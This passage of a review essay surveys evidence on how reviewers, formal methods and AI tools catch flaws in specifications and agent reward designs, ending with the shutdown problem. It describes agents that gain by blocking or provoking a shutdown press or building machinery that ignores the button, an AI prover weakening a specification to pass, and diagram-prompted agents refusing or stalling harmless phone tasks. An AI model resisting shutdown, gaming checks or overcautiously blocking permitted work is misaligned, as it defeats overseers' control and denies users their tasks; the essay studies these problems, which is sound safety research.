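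The belief can reverse the ranking of two routes under the same reward. In the models that the researchers used to generate routes, the penalty was 1 for each step and 100 for a fall. On slippery ground, the elf had a one-in-three chance of slipping beside a hole. A short cut past one hole that saves two steps is worth taking on stable ground, but on slippery ground it adds an average penalty of about 33.

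Participants gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new position, and interrupting a plan by placing obstacles. The instructions changed how likely participants thought a slip was, and those who thought it more likely favoured routes further from the holes. Overall, the instructions shifted feedback by about one standard deviation. The measured change in belief accounted for roughly half of that shift among people shown pictures of dry grass, and a third among those shown ice. The effect of beliefs did not differ detectably between the three types of feedback.

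The rest of the shift may have come from beliefs that a single five-point question didn't capture, or from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The instructions were also unusually blunt, and real misunderstandings may be subtler. But as in a design review, participants had to judge plans without seeing the results.

A reviewer who wrongly believes that users will ignore polarising posts could approve a reward for clicks without making any error in reasoning. The alignment score may not reveal this mistake, because if the expert ranks plans under the same false belief, a reward function can agree fully with the ranking and still be wrong. Ranking recordings of finished runs is more reliable, since the expert can see what happened, such as whether a car crashed, but somebody has to run an agent first. Shaheen and colleagues add that a cautious person may keep stopping an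 agent before it can show that a route is safe.

Before training, reviewers could instead write down how they expect the world to respond to the agent, such as how often a user will click after seeing angry posts for a week. The engineers could then compare those estimates with their data or simulator before anyone debates the reward weights.

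## Trials of review procedures, examples and automated checks

Two people can find very different numbers of flaws in the same design, written in the same notation, depending on how they read it. One may check each step for a particular mistake, while the other reads from start to finish and hopes to notice whatever is wrong. Software engineers have measured this difference in experiments on *inspection*, in which several people read a requirements document separately and then combine the faults they found.

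### Checklists and scenarios

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested three methods on 48 graduate students in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, in a paper with almost the same title, *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

The documents described a water-level monitor for a steam plant and a car's cruise control. Most of the text was in SCR, a formal notation that uses tables, which makes the experiment more relevant to formal agent designs than a study of ordinary prose. Readers spent up to two hours alone with a document and then met in teams of three. Each team used one of these methods:

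- **Ad hoc:** Everyone had a list of fault types and looked for all of them in whatever way they liked.
- **Checklist:** Everyone had the same detailed questions, such as whether the document defines every interface clearly.
- **Scenario:** Each member had a different step-by-step procedure for one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions and another for missing or ambiguous ones.

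The researchers scored the teams against faults they had found in the two documents, 42 in one and 26 in the other, and did not seed any faults.

| Average share of known faults found by a team | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
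| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The notation was the same in every column, so the gains from scenarios came from how readers used it. Averaged over both documents, professional teams using scenarios found 38% of the faults, while the other professional teams found 21%. But each figure for professionals comes from only two teams. Teams that started with scenarios also had to use them for the second document, so the scenario teams may simply have been better. The experiment did not measure the false alarm rate.

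Checklists were no better than ad hoc reading, and among professionals they were worse. Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and come without a concrete method for answering them. "Could the agent gain by manipulating users?" is such a question. With a scenario, the reviewer would instead list everything the agent's choices affect, mark whatever also affects the reward, and compare the marked items with a list of things the designers want left alone. The path-tracing tests for causal influence diagrams already work this way. A second reviewer could compare the agent's reward for doing nothing with its reward for acting, and a third could check whether any arrows missing from the diagram should be there.

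Even with scenarios, the professionals missed more than 60% of the known faults. The students did better, perhaps because they were taking a course in formal methods and were more comfortable with the notation.

Team meetings didn't help. Professional teams found another 5% of the faults at their meetings but left out 7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that members forgot these faults or were talked out of them. A laboratory that holds review meetings should therefore keep the list each reviewer wrote before the meeting.

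### Reading as a tester, designer or user

*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, reports that scenario readers in the 1995 experiment were no worse than others at finding faults outside their assigned class, despite their narrow assignment.

Basili and colleagues tested a related method, *perspective-based reading*, on software developers at NASA. A tester reads the document and writes tests for every requirement, a designer sketches a design from it, and a user drafts a manual. Each reader also answers questions while working. For example, the tester answers whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result.

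This experiment did use seeded flaws. Two documents described everyday systems, a cash machine (29 flaws) and a parking garage (27 flaws). Two others described NASA flight software and had 15 flaws each. Twelve developers took part in a pilot in 1994 and 14 others in the main run in 1995. All used their usual technique on the first day and perspective-based reading on the second. They worked alone, and the researchers later combined their results to estimate what teams of three would have found.

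| Average detection rate of simulated teams | Usual technique | Perspective-based | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994, everyday systems | 44% | 53% | 0.07 |
| 1994, NASA software | 30% | 31% | 0.43 |
| 1995, everyday systems | 48% | 62% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA software | 79% | 85% | 0.04 |

Most of the gain seems to have come from individual readers finding more flaws, although the method is designed to have different perspectives cover different parts of a document. On the everyday systems in 1995, the average reader's detection rate rose from 24.6% to 32.1%. If three readers find flaws independently, those rates give team totals of about 57% and 69%, a rise of 12 points. The simulated teams improved by 14 points, so the perspectives seem to have added little by reducing overlap. This calculation is rough because it treats all readers and all flaws as alike.

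Detection in the NASA documents rose from about 30% in the pilot to about 80% in the main run, the largest change in the table and one unrelated to reading technique. Between the two runs, the researchers shortened those documents, corrected errors in the background descriptions, added practice on a NASA sample and moved the developers from their desks to a classroom. Because these changes happened together and the two runs used different developers, it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Still, shortening design documents may be a good first step for a team that wants better reviews.

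*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015), a Shape of Code blog post named after the paper whose data it reanalysed, found that perspective-based reading made no noticeable difference to flaw detection. Detection depended on the type of document and the reading order, with people finding more flaws in the first document they read that day than in the second. The technique did affect false alarms, but the effect depended on the reader's experience.

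The order of reading also complicates the comparison in the table. On the first day, everyone read a NASA document and then an everyday one. On the second day, when they used perspective-based reading, the everyday document came first. Perspective-based reading therefore had the better slot for everyday documents and the worse one for NASA documents, which may be why its advantage in 1995 was 14 points on everyday documents and only 6 on NASA ones. If order affected both kinds equally, the advantage without that effect was about 10 points. Some of that could be practice, since nobody used the techniques in the opposite order.

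Later experiments didn't settle the matter. Ciolkowski (2009) combined the available results in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* and found no clear benefit. Teams that used the method on requirements documents did better than ad hoc teams but worse than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias. The good result for checklists conflicts with Porter and Votta's findings. Perhaps the checklists differed in quality, since a list of precise questions can be close to a scenario.

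### Counterexamples and lists of paths

Software can carry out some of these procedures. In the grid game from the experiments on logic, for example, an agent has to reach the cell (4, 0) and stay in the bottom two rows, and it loses if it comes next to an opponent at (2, 2). To look for a flaw in that specification, a tool needs the legal moves, the two rules and a definition of losing. It then searches for a route that obeys both rules and still loses.

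If the tool checks every route in order of length, from one move upward, the first losing route it finds is the shortest. Here it has six moves: right, right, up, right, right, down. A reader can quickly see that this route passes the opponent. If the tool finds no losing route within the 30 steps allowed, the specification is safe on that map, which people find hard to establish by hand.

Verification tools usually search for behaviour that breaks the specification, but a check for incentive flaws searches for bad behaviour that obeys it, so somebody has to define "bad" separately. For a reward function, the tool can compute the best policy and show how the agent would behave under it. Booth and colleagues used this kind of computation to score their participants' reward functions. In the diamond grid, it would show the agent pushing a rock into the goal area when the penalty is 0.2. But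 if the model of the grid left out the computer terminal, the tool would never show the agent using it, and a reviewer might approve the design because the result was clean.

The equivalent for a causal influence diagram is a list of incentive paths. PyCID, a Python library, lets a program build such a diagram and analyse it. To find every variable that admits an instrumental control incentive, software can do the following:

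1. Start at the decision and follow the arrows forwards, marking every variable it reaches.
2. Start at the utility nodes and follow the arrows backwards, marking every variable it reaches.
3. List the variables with both marks.
4. For each one, show the shortest path from the decision to a utility node that passes through it.

Making the list takes little computation even when the diagram has thousands of paths, because the software needs to visit each arrow only once in each direction. The reviewer gets one example path per variable and can ask whether the agent should be using it.

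Evidence on whether such output helps people is mostly indirect. In Hurley and colleagues' study, participants drew their own routes, with no tool to give them a losing one, and did not become detectably more accurate. Muslimani and colleagues' participants chose better reward functions when software showed how well each one agreed with an expert's ranking. A ready-made counterexample should help more than an instruction to think of one, because the reviewer only has to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. This is an inference from how the task works, which an experiment with seeded flaws could test.

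### When a proof supports the wrong statement

A mathematical proof can also expose a faulty specification, but one audit shows how much it can miss. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had language models, mainly Kimi-K3, write specifications for 3,037 programming exercises in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Each specification has a *precondition*, which states what inputs are allowed, and two versions of a *postcondition*, which states what makes an output correct. A computer can run the second version on test cases. The researchers tried to prove that the two versions agree on every allowed input.

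One of the researchers also compared 300 of the specifications with the original exercises by hand. All 300 had already passed a set of tests and a review by AI judges. They contained 14 known specification errors:

| How the error came to light | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| Human review only | 9 |
| Proof attempt only | 2 |
| Both | 3 |

Human review therefore found 12 of the 14 errors (86%), and proof attempts found five (36%). The true rates may be lower, because the 14 errors don't include any that both methods missed.

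The computer had already accepted a proof in each of the nine cases where only the reviewer caught the error. For example, an exercise might ask for the largest number that appears exactly once in a list. If the model leaves out "exactly once", its postcondition accepts a number when it is in the list and nothing in the list is larger, and the runnable version checks the same thing. Given the list 3, 7, 7, both versions accept 7, although the right answer is 3. The proof correctly shows that the two versions agree on every list, but it doesn't check whether either one matches the exercise. A proof about an agent's reward has the same limit, as the faulty rock penalty in the diamond grid showed.

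Proof attempts caught two errors that the reviewer had missed. In one, the specification contained a line of the form

∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B.

A reader naturally takes i < n → A ↔ B to mean that for every i below n, A is true exactly when B is. But Lean groups it as (i < n → A) ↔ B. When i is n or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so B has to be true as well, and the specification therefore rejected every possible output. The other error involved decimal arithmetic whose definition is inaccessible to Lean's proofs, so nobody could prove or disprove that the versions agreed.

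Failed proof attempts exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037 exercises, and for 26 of these they produced a specific input on which the two versions disagreed.

The researchers separately checked specifications that their own trained models had written and that the automated tests and judges had accepted. Proofs showed that the two versions of the postcondition agreed in 99.2% of cases. But two researchers reviewed a sample of 100 and found that ten were wrong. All ten allowed inputs that the exercise had ruled out and that random testing had rarely reached. A similar mistake in an agent design would be to leave out a limit on where the agent may operate.

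The reviewer did far better than the inspection teams of the 1990s, but had short exercises with exact descriptions to compare against. Designers seldom describe what they want from an agent so precisely. The audit also recorded an error only if the reviewer provided a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file that passed the tests. A rule like this should keep false alarms low. Laboratories could adapt it by asking anyone who reports an incentive flaw to describe a behaviour that would earn a high reward but that the designers would reject.

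### Diagrams and specifications drafted by AI

Language models can draft both specifications and diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, the agent builds its causal influence diagram with PyCID, and a function checks the diagram for structural mistakes such as loops and disconnected parts. The function can't detect missing arrows.

The diagrams made agents more cautious. On 4,050 tests involving harmful code, GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with a diagram and 31% with a standard safety prompt. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 51% and 42%. On harmless phone tasks, completion rates fell by up to 14%, mainly because agents asked for permission before reading the user's text messages. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

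Refusal rates don't show whether the diagrams were accurate or whether a human reviewer could use them to find a flaw. The diagrams also leave out what training actually rewards, which a reviewer needs to know because incentive flaws come from it. In the paper's example, the utility nodes are helpfulness and safety, which are what the developers want from the agent. An agent can't be relied on to know what its training rewards.

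Drafting from a faulty design carries another risk, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured directly. They gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. Verification software then checked the program against it. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail. For 903 faulty programs, the results were:

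| Model | Faithful specification | Faulty program passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24% | 8% |

In the remaining cases, the specification was invalid, wrong or too complex to classify. GPT-5.5 produced many that were too complex, so its true share of faithful specifications could be noticeably higher. The researchers classified specifications by running test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning.

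Faulty programs usually passed because their specifications described what the programs did instead of what they were required to do. A model that drafts a safety specification after reading a flawed reward function could likewise write the flaw into the specification.

As a possible remedy, Wang, Chen and colleagues had three models work out the intended behaviour before seeing the program. Successes on faulty programs hardly changed, rising from 676 to 680 in total. Adding rounds of revision raised the total to 799, though GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without it.

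The specifications in the Lean audit were much more accurate, with 14 known errors in 300. The models that wrote them had up to 18 rounds of repair and could check their drafts against test cases from known correct solutions. Designers of a new agent have no such solution, but they could write down examples of behaviour they would accept or reject before anyone drafts the specification.

### AI reviewers with and without a specification

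A model can also review a program directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in plain language what is true at each point in a program and then decides whether the program meets the written requirement. The table below shows their results converted to detection and false alarm rates. For the formal method, a program counts as flagged if it fails verification for any reason, including an invalid specification.

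| Model | Detection, plain language | False alarms, plain language | Detection, formal | False alarms, formal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 40% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 13% | 96% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75% | 22% | 92% | 84% |

The formal method rejects nearly every program, which is why it appears to catch more faults. The plain-language method is much better at telling good programs from bad ones, especially with GPT-5.5. The comparison is approximate because the plain-language results cover only 557 programs, while the formal results cover all 1,403. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 work through loops in more detail, it used almost four times as many tokens and its detection rate fell from 94% to 66%.

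Those reviewers had a written requirement. Zietsman (2026) tested review without one in three small, contrived experiments, each with five short Python functions. Every function had a planted bug, and each model reviewed each function five times. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one page count, Claude found all of them every time.

Bugs that broke a specialist convention were harder. In the last experiment, four AI reviewers found these bugs in the following number of runs out of five:

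| What the function dealt with | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The aircraft function had the reserve times for jet and piston planes swapped. In all five runs, Claude stated that the swapped times were the official rule.

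Tests based on written examples of correct behaviour caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote them to target bugs whose location was already known. The results therefore show that a written convention can expose a bug, but do not show how often a real specification would. All the functions were faulty, so the experiments could not measure a false alarm rate.

Small clues in the code also changed the results. Amazon Q found the gas bug in all five runs when the code included an unused line that hinted at it, but in two after Zietsman removed that line. In another experiment, Zietsman discovered that the code comments stated the conventions, which gave the reviewer a specification it was not meant to have. Zietsman had to rewrite the comments and start again.

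Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they miss different things. If four reviewers each had an independent 80% chance of catching a bug, all four would miss it less than 0.2% of the time. But all four models missed the medical rule in all 20 runs, presumably because all of them lacked that knowledge. Repeating the review or adding another model with the same gap in knowledge wouldn't help.

A written specification doesn't guarantee a good AI review either. Zietsman cites research by Jin and Chen in which models often misjudged whether code met its requirements, and more complex prompts made this worse. Zietsman also cites a study in which reviews based on human-written specifications led developers to adopt 90.9% more of the AI's suggestions, but that figure doesn't measure how many defects the reviews found.

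Some conventions exist only inside a company, so a model can't learn them from public training data. The list of things an agent should leave alone may well be one of these. A model reviewing the recommender could work out that posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, but it might describe this as the product working as intended unless the designers had written down that the agent should leave users' opinions alone.

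## Surveys and field reports on formal methods in industry

Most experiments on notations last a few hours and use small examples. Surveys and field reports cover larger systems and months of work, but they rarely have a comparison group, and most of their authors and respondents chose to work with formal methods. None of them covers incentive flaws.

### Engineers at Bosch

*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch. All had some experience with formal methods, though about half had less than two years. Eighteen engineers (44%) found formal notations hard to understand, 14 (34%) found them easy, and nine chose neither. Of the 11 self-rated experts, five found the notations hard and three found them easy.

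One verification expert said that even very experienced engineers can struggle to tell what a formula means for the system at hand. An expert safety engineer said of temporal logic, "Often you just think you understood correctly what they mean." This fits the capture-the-flag experiment, where people familiar with formal methods were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Engineers found it even harder to find inconsistent specifications, with 30 of the 41 (73%) calling it hard. These figures are based on opinions, so they can't be read as detection rates.

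In a second study, 13 of the engineers worked with the output of a *model checker*, a program that searches a model's possible behaviours. If one breaks the specification, the program prints an error trace, which lists the states leading to the failure. The engineers first studied the raw output for an airbag system, then a more complex power-steering system with a written explanation of the error. In both systems, the requirements for the parts did not guarantee what the whole system had to do. The explanation quoted the conflicting requirements in structured English and identified the first sign of the error, a steering channel that had become passive when it should have been in control.

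| Correct answers out of 13 | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both conflicting components | 8 | 10 |
| All conflicting requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Reason for the conflict | 4 | 11 |
| Suitable fix | 4 | 9 |

The last two rows count only people who had identified at least some of the conflicting requirements. The engineers did better on the second system even though it was harder, but they had practiced on the first, and there was no control group. The explanation named the conflicting requirements, so the engineers could partly copy their answers from it. The fixes are better evidence, because the explanation didn't suggest any. All 13 engineers, including the four who didn't find a suitable fix, agreed that the explanation made them more confident in their understanding.

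Software that lists the incentive paths in an agent design could use similar plain-language explanations. "The agent can get more clicks by changing users' opinions" is easier for reviewers to judge than a chain of variable names.

Only four of the 13 thought they would at least probably use the explanations in their own projects, mainly because the method didn't fit their existing tools. In the survey, a systems engineer said that many projects use the code checker QA-C because it is extremely easy to use, although two rivals find more defects. The engineer also advised keeping the formal parts away from users. That can work for code checkers, since nearly everyone wants software that doesn't crash, but not for an agent's incentives, because somebody has to decide what the agent should leave alone and check that the specification covers it.

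### Who answers the surveys

Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, received answers from 130 of the 170 experts they invited. This is a high response rate, but the organisers chose people for their standing in the field, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Respondents could select up to 12 obstacles to wider use in industry. The most common were:

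- Engineers lack proper training (71.5%).
- Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance (66.9%).
- Formal methods are poorly integrated into industrial design (66.9%).
- The learning curve is steep (63.8%).

The experts also chose up to four research priorities. More efficient verification algorithms were the most common choice (70%), and more expressive and user-friendly notations were the least common of the named options (31.5%). At Bosch, by contrast, 23 of the 41 engineers (56%) could "definitely" imagine using formal methods if the notations were easier to understand. The two surveys asked different questions, but people who have spent their careers working with these notations may underestimate how hard others find them.

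For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018) advertised an open survey on mailing lists and in online professional groups. They received 216 responses, an estimated response rate of 1% to 2%. Only 36 respondents had never applied formal methods in any field. Respondents rated scaling to large systems as the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. Gleirscher and Marmsoler conclude that people find formal methods useful but hard to use. They inferred usefulness mainly from respondents' plans to use the methods more, and difficulty from the obstacle ratings. People who had given up on formal methods had little reason to answer, so the survey probably overstates enthusiasm.

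For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who prove that programs meet their specifications, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most interviewees came from academia and 17 had helped to develop tools they used, though nearly all discussed industrial projects. Nineteen said the work takes a lot of expertise. Eleven said either that verification is feasible only when the requirements are well defined or that it is of little use when they are unclear. This is a serious obstacle for agent designs, since a requirement such as "don't manipulate users" is far from well defined.

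Some interviewees checked finished specifications by reading them, which they described as error-prone. One said that "specifications are harder to understand than the code". Others compared specifications with existing documents or tried them on test cases.

Recent work often draws on the same small community. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) recruited participants through a university course on formal methods, LinkedIn profiles that listed verification skills, and a verification tool's mailing list. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) lists the same leading obstacles as Garavel and colleagues, in the same words, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings. The work is part of a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to explore how ordinary developers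 could use formal tools without intensive training.

This evidence supports the view that training is a major obstacle to adoption. It doesn't show how much training a reviewer needs, because the surveys mostly group the difficulty of reading a specification with that of writing one, running the tools and completing proofs.

### How Amazon's engineers found design bugs

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) gives a more detailed account of what formalising a design can reveal. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had used TLA+, a language based on sets and logic, on ten large systems. They wrote down a design and the properties it should have, then used a model checker to look for behaviour that violated those properties.

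| Design | What came to light | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early versions of the DynamoDB database | Several bugs | An engineer wrote informal proofs |
| Later DynamoDB design | A bug that could lose data | The model checker found an error trace of 35 steps |
| Network algorithm for the S3 storage service | Two bugs, then more in proposed improvements | Model checker |
| Algorithm with a known bug | The known bug, then a fault in the planned fix | Model checker |
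| Another algorithm | Several important ambiguities in the documentation | An engineer wrote a specification |
| Part of a lock manager | Nothing, although it contained a bug | The engineers had not checked for that type of bug |

The article gives no example of someone finding a bug by reading a finished specification. Human review also did poorly on the hardest bugs. The data-loss bug had survived extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing. The team with the known bug had already reviewed its fix when the model checker found another sequence of events that caused the same problem.

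Newcombe and colleagues explain that engineers usually design for the case where everything works, then try to imagine what could go wrong, but almost always stop before they reach the rarest combinations of events. With TLA+, engineers state what must go right and what they assume about the system's environment, and the software searches for failures. People therefore don't have to keep looking after they find one plan that works. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment may have gone wrong by stopping at that point.

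This approach can miss flaws that engineers don't check for. The lock manager's engineers had not checked whether the system would eventually make progress, so the model checker did not reveal that it might fail to. Likewise, checking whether a recommender gains by changing users' opinions won't reveal that it can edit its own click counter.

Some failures come from feedback rather than from a mistake in the logic. When a server slows down briefly, its clients may repeat their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further. In 2015, Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict such behaviour. AWS has since turned to simulation. A recommender that retrains on clicks from users it has influenced has a similar feedback loop.

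### From TLA+ to easier languages and lighter methods

The 2015 article reported that engineers at all levels could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two to three weeks. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled with it as AWS expanded its use beyond the first teams. The early users included volunteers who had taught themselves on evenings and weekends, so their experience was a poor guide to how other engineers would manage.

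AWS therefore also adopted P, a language in which engineers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages, which is how many AWS programmers already thought about their systems. P helped remove several design bugs when the S3 team changed the service so that readers would always see the latest data. Brooker and Desai don't say whether the engineers found these bugs while writing the model or by running the model checker. They also don't compare the number of bugs found with P and with TLA+, so AWS's choice of P is evidence that the language is easier to adopt, but not that it helps reviewers catch more flaws.

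AWS also uses lighter methods that test running code. In *property-based testing*, engineers state a property the code should have, and software tries many inputs to see whether it holds. For one part of S3, automated tools check each change in hundreds of millions of scenarios before release, according to Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning*. Reviewers of an agent design could use such methods once they had a simulator, but not while the design existed only on paper.

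Another AWS tool, PObserve, compares a system's logs with the behaviour its P specification allows. A similar comparison could sometimes reveal a missing arrow in a causal influence diagram. For example, if a reviewer saw in the logs that a company was retraining its click model on recent clicks, they would know that a diagram that treats the model as fixed was wrong.

### Why formalising finds errors

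Many case studies report that engineers find errors when they turn informal requirements into formal ones. Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, give five possible explanations:

- **Precision:** The notation forces the writer to settle details that prose can leave vague.
- **Restating:** Putting the requirements into any new form exposes errors, even if that form is ordinary English.
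- **Expertise:** People who know formal methods are also good at spotting errors.
- **Effort:** The work makes people spend more time on the requirements.
- **Automation:** Software finds errors that people miss.

These explanations lead to different advice. If effort is the main cause, a laboratory could give its reviewers more time with the design document. If restating is the cause, a reviewer could rewrite the design in plain English. There is a strong reason to use a formal notation only if precision or automation is the cause.

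Habli and Rae proposed an experiment in which people would restate a set of requirements and report any problems. The researchers would vary each of the five factors and count the distinct problems found. Even two levels of each factor would give 32 combinations, or 320 participants at ten people per combination. Habli and Rae did not know how large the groups would need to be. They suggested that a supporter of each explanation agree beforehand that the test was fair.

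Amazon's experience with DynamoDB comes closest to isolating the effect of automation. Tim Rath had already written detailed informal proofs for the mechanisms he created, and he then spent a couple of weeks restating the design precisely in TLA+. The model checker still found the data-loss bug, so his expertise, his effort and the precise restatement had not been enough without an automated search. The precise specification was still necessary, because a model checker can't search a prose document.

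The engineer found the ambiguities in the documentation without using a model checker. However, the work combined restating the algorithm, making it precise and spending extra time on it, so this case doesn't show whether a careful rewrite in English would have worked as well.

Some evidence also suggests that success doesn't depend on long experience with the notation. The engineer who worked on the known bug spent only two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification. In another case, two engineers wrote very different specifications of the same algorithm and found the same bug. But all of them were skilled engineers, and the first had an algorithm already known to be faulty.

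In both tests at Bosch, a model checker had already found the conflict, and the main intended difference was how the result was presented to the engineers. They answered better when they had the explanation, which suggests that automation helps less when people can't interpret its output. The comparison is weak because the tests used different systems and were subject to a practice effect.

The surveys and interviews don't separate the five explanations. Twelve of Brugger and colleagues' 29 interviewees described finding bugs in code or specifications as a success, but the study didn't compare them with equally skilled people who spent the same time on an informal review. Counting the errors found can also mislead, because a notation can introduce errors, as broadcast events seem to have done in the aircraft collision-avoidance specification.

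A smaller experiment could test the explanations that matter most to reviewers of agent designs. Four groups would spend the same time on a design document with seeded flaws:

1. The first group would reread the document.
2. The second would rewrite it in plain English.
3. The third would draw a causal influence diagram.
4. The fourth would draw a diagram and see a software-generated list of its incentive paths.

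If the second group found more flaws than the first, restating would be the likely reason. If the third group found more than the second, that would suggest the notation helped, and if the fourth found more than the third, that would suggest automation helped.

### When AI writes the proofs

AI could remove some of the obstacles that engineers describe. Twelve of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees named the proof as one of the hardest parts of the work, and twelve raised the problem of maintaining proofs as the code changes. Eight interviewees looked forward to AI that would generate specifications or proofs. Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to help developers write formal models and specifications.

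Faster proofs would make human review a larger share of the work. Suppose a team spends 10 hours writing a specification, 80 hours proving that the program meets it and 10 hours reviewing the specification. If AI cuts the proof to 5 hours, review rises from 10% of the total to 40%. Engineers would need less training in constructing proofs, but they would still need to understand what had been proved. The division among Bosch's experts suggests that this skill doesn't come automatically with experience.

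The reviewer also needs to know whether the specification has changed. One engineer interviewed by Brugger and colleagues described coping with a difficult proof by "reducing our expectations", which meant removing requirements. An AI system told to produce a proof could do the same. A team could guard against this by approving the specification before the AI starts and requiring a person to approve any later change.

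Proofs also depend on assumptions about the unverified parts of a system, a difficulty that eight interviewees raised. For example, a proof that a recommender gains nothing by changing users' opinions might assume that nobody retrains its click model. A reviewer would have to read the assumptions as carefully as the conclusion to notice that dependence.

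## How flaws in agent designs and training environments have been found

The closest evidence on how people catch incentive flaws comes from published case reports of particular flaws in agent designs. Each describes a flaw that somebody exposed with a certain notation or test, but nobody recorded how many flaws the same method missed, so the reports give no detection rate. Researchers studying small theoretical agents usually found the flaw on paper, while those training large language models more often seem to have found it after a model had exploited it.

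### Compensating an agent for being stopped

To solve the shutdown problem, Soares and colleagues wanted a single *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes, for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent had to shut down when the button was pressed, not prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. It also had to build only machines that obey the button.

The first design considered gave the agent a fixed score for shutting down. If that score is lower than what the agent expects from continuing to run, the agent gains by blocking the shutdown button. If it is higher, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by deliberately causing harm. A fixed score can't stay equal to what the agent expects from continuing, because that changes with the agent's prospects.

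Utility indifference replaces the fixed score with a correction. Let a be the agent's first action, U_N its score for normal operation and U_S its score for shutting down. After a press, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the reward it would expect if nobody pressed the button. The second cancels whatever reward it expects from shutting down. The expected total is then the same whether or not someone presses the button.

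Soares and colleagues found two flaws by working through the algebra. In their first example, an agent writes control software for heavy machinery. Suppose that software which obeys the button costs 1 unit of normal utility to write, and that machines which ignore the button would do damage worth 1,000 in a shutdown:

| | Software obeys the button | Software ignores the button |
| --- | --- | --- |
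| Normal score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. It would do so even if the damage were a million, because the correction offsets every loss.

In the second example, the agent's normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected score from 5 to 10.

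The coin flaw comes from the condition "no press", which also made the factory robot work fast and cause faults. If do-notation replaced this condition, both options would score 5. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, an approach that causal indifference later used. They expected the machinery flaw to be harder to fix.

Stuart Armstrong, who invented utility indifference, helped find the flaws as one of the paper's four authors. Someone new to the formula might not think to test it with a coin and a mechanical arm. The four analysed a variation on Armstrong's version. His original avoids the machinery flaw but still makes the agent act on false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles.

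Carey and Everitt later proved that utility indifference works under certain assumptions. One is that, whatever the agent did first, it can still shut down itself and any machines it has built. The machinery example violates this assumption. A reviewer could check whether a design meets the assumption without having to invent the example.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result for problems in which an agent can shut down, earning 0 from then on, or rewire itself to receive a constant reward more than twice the best ordinary one. No single reward function can meet all five requirements in all of these problems. The paper proposes using several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh a safety rule.

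### A plus sign in place of a minus

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), an agent doesn't know what a person values and learns it from the person's actions. An order to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be bad, so the agent has a reason to obey even without special code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in 2017, but they assumed that the agent's beliefs about the person's values are sound.

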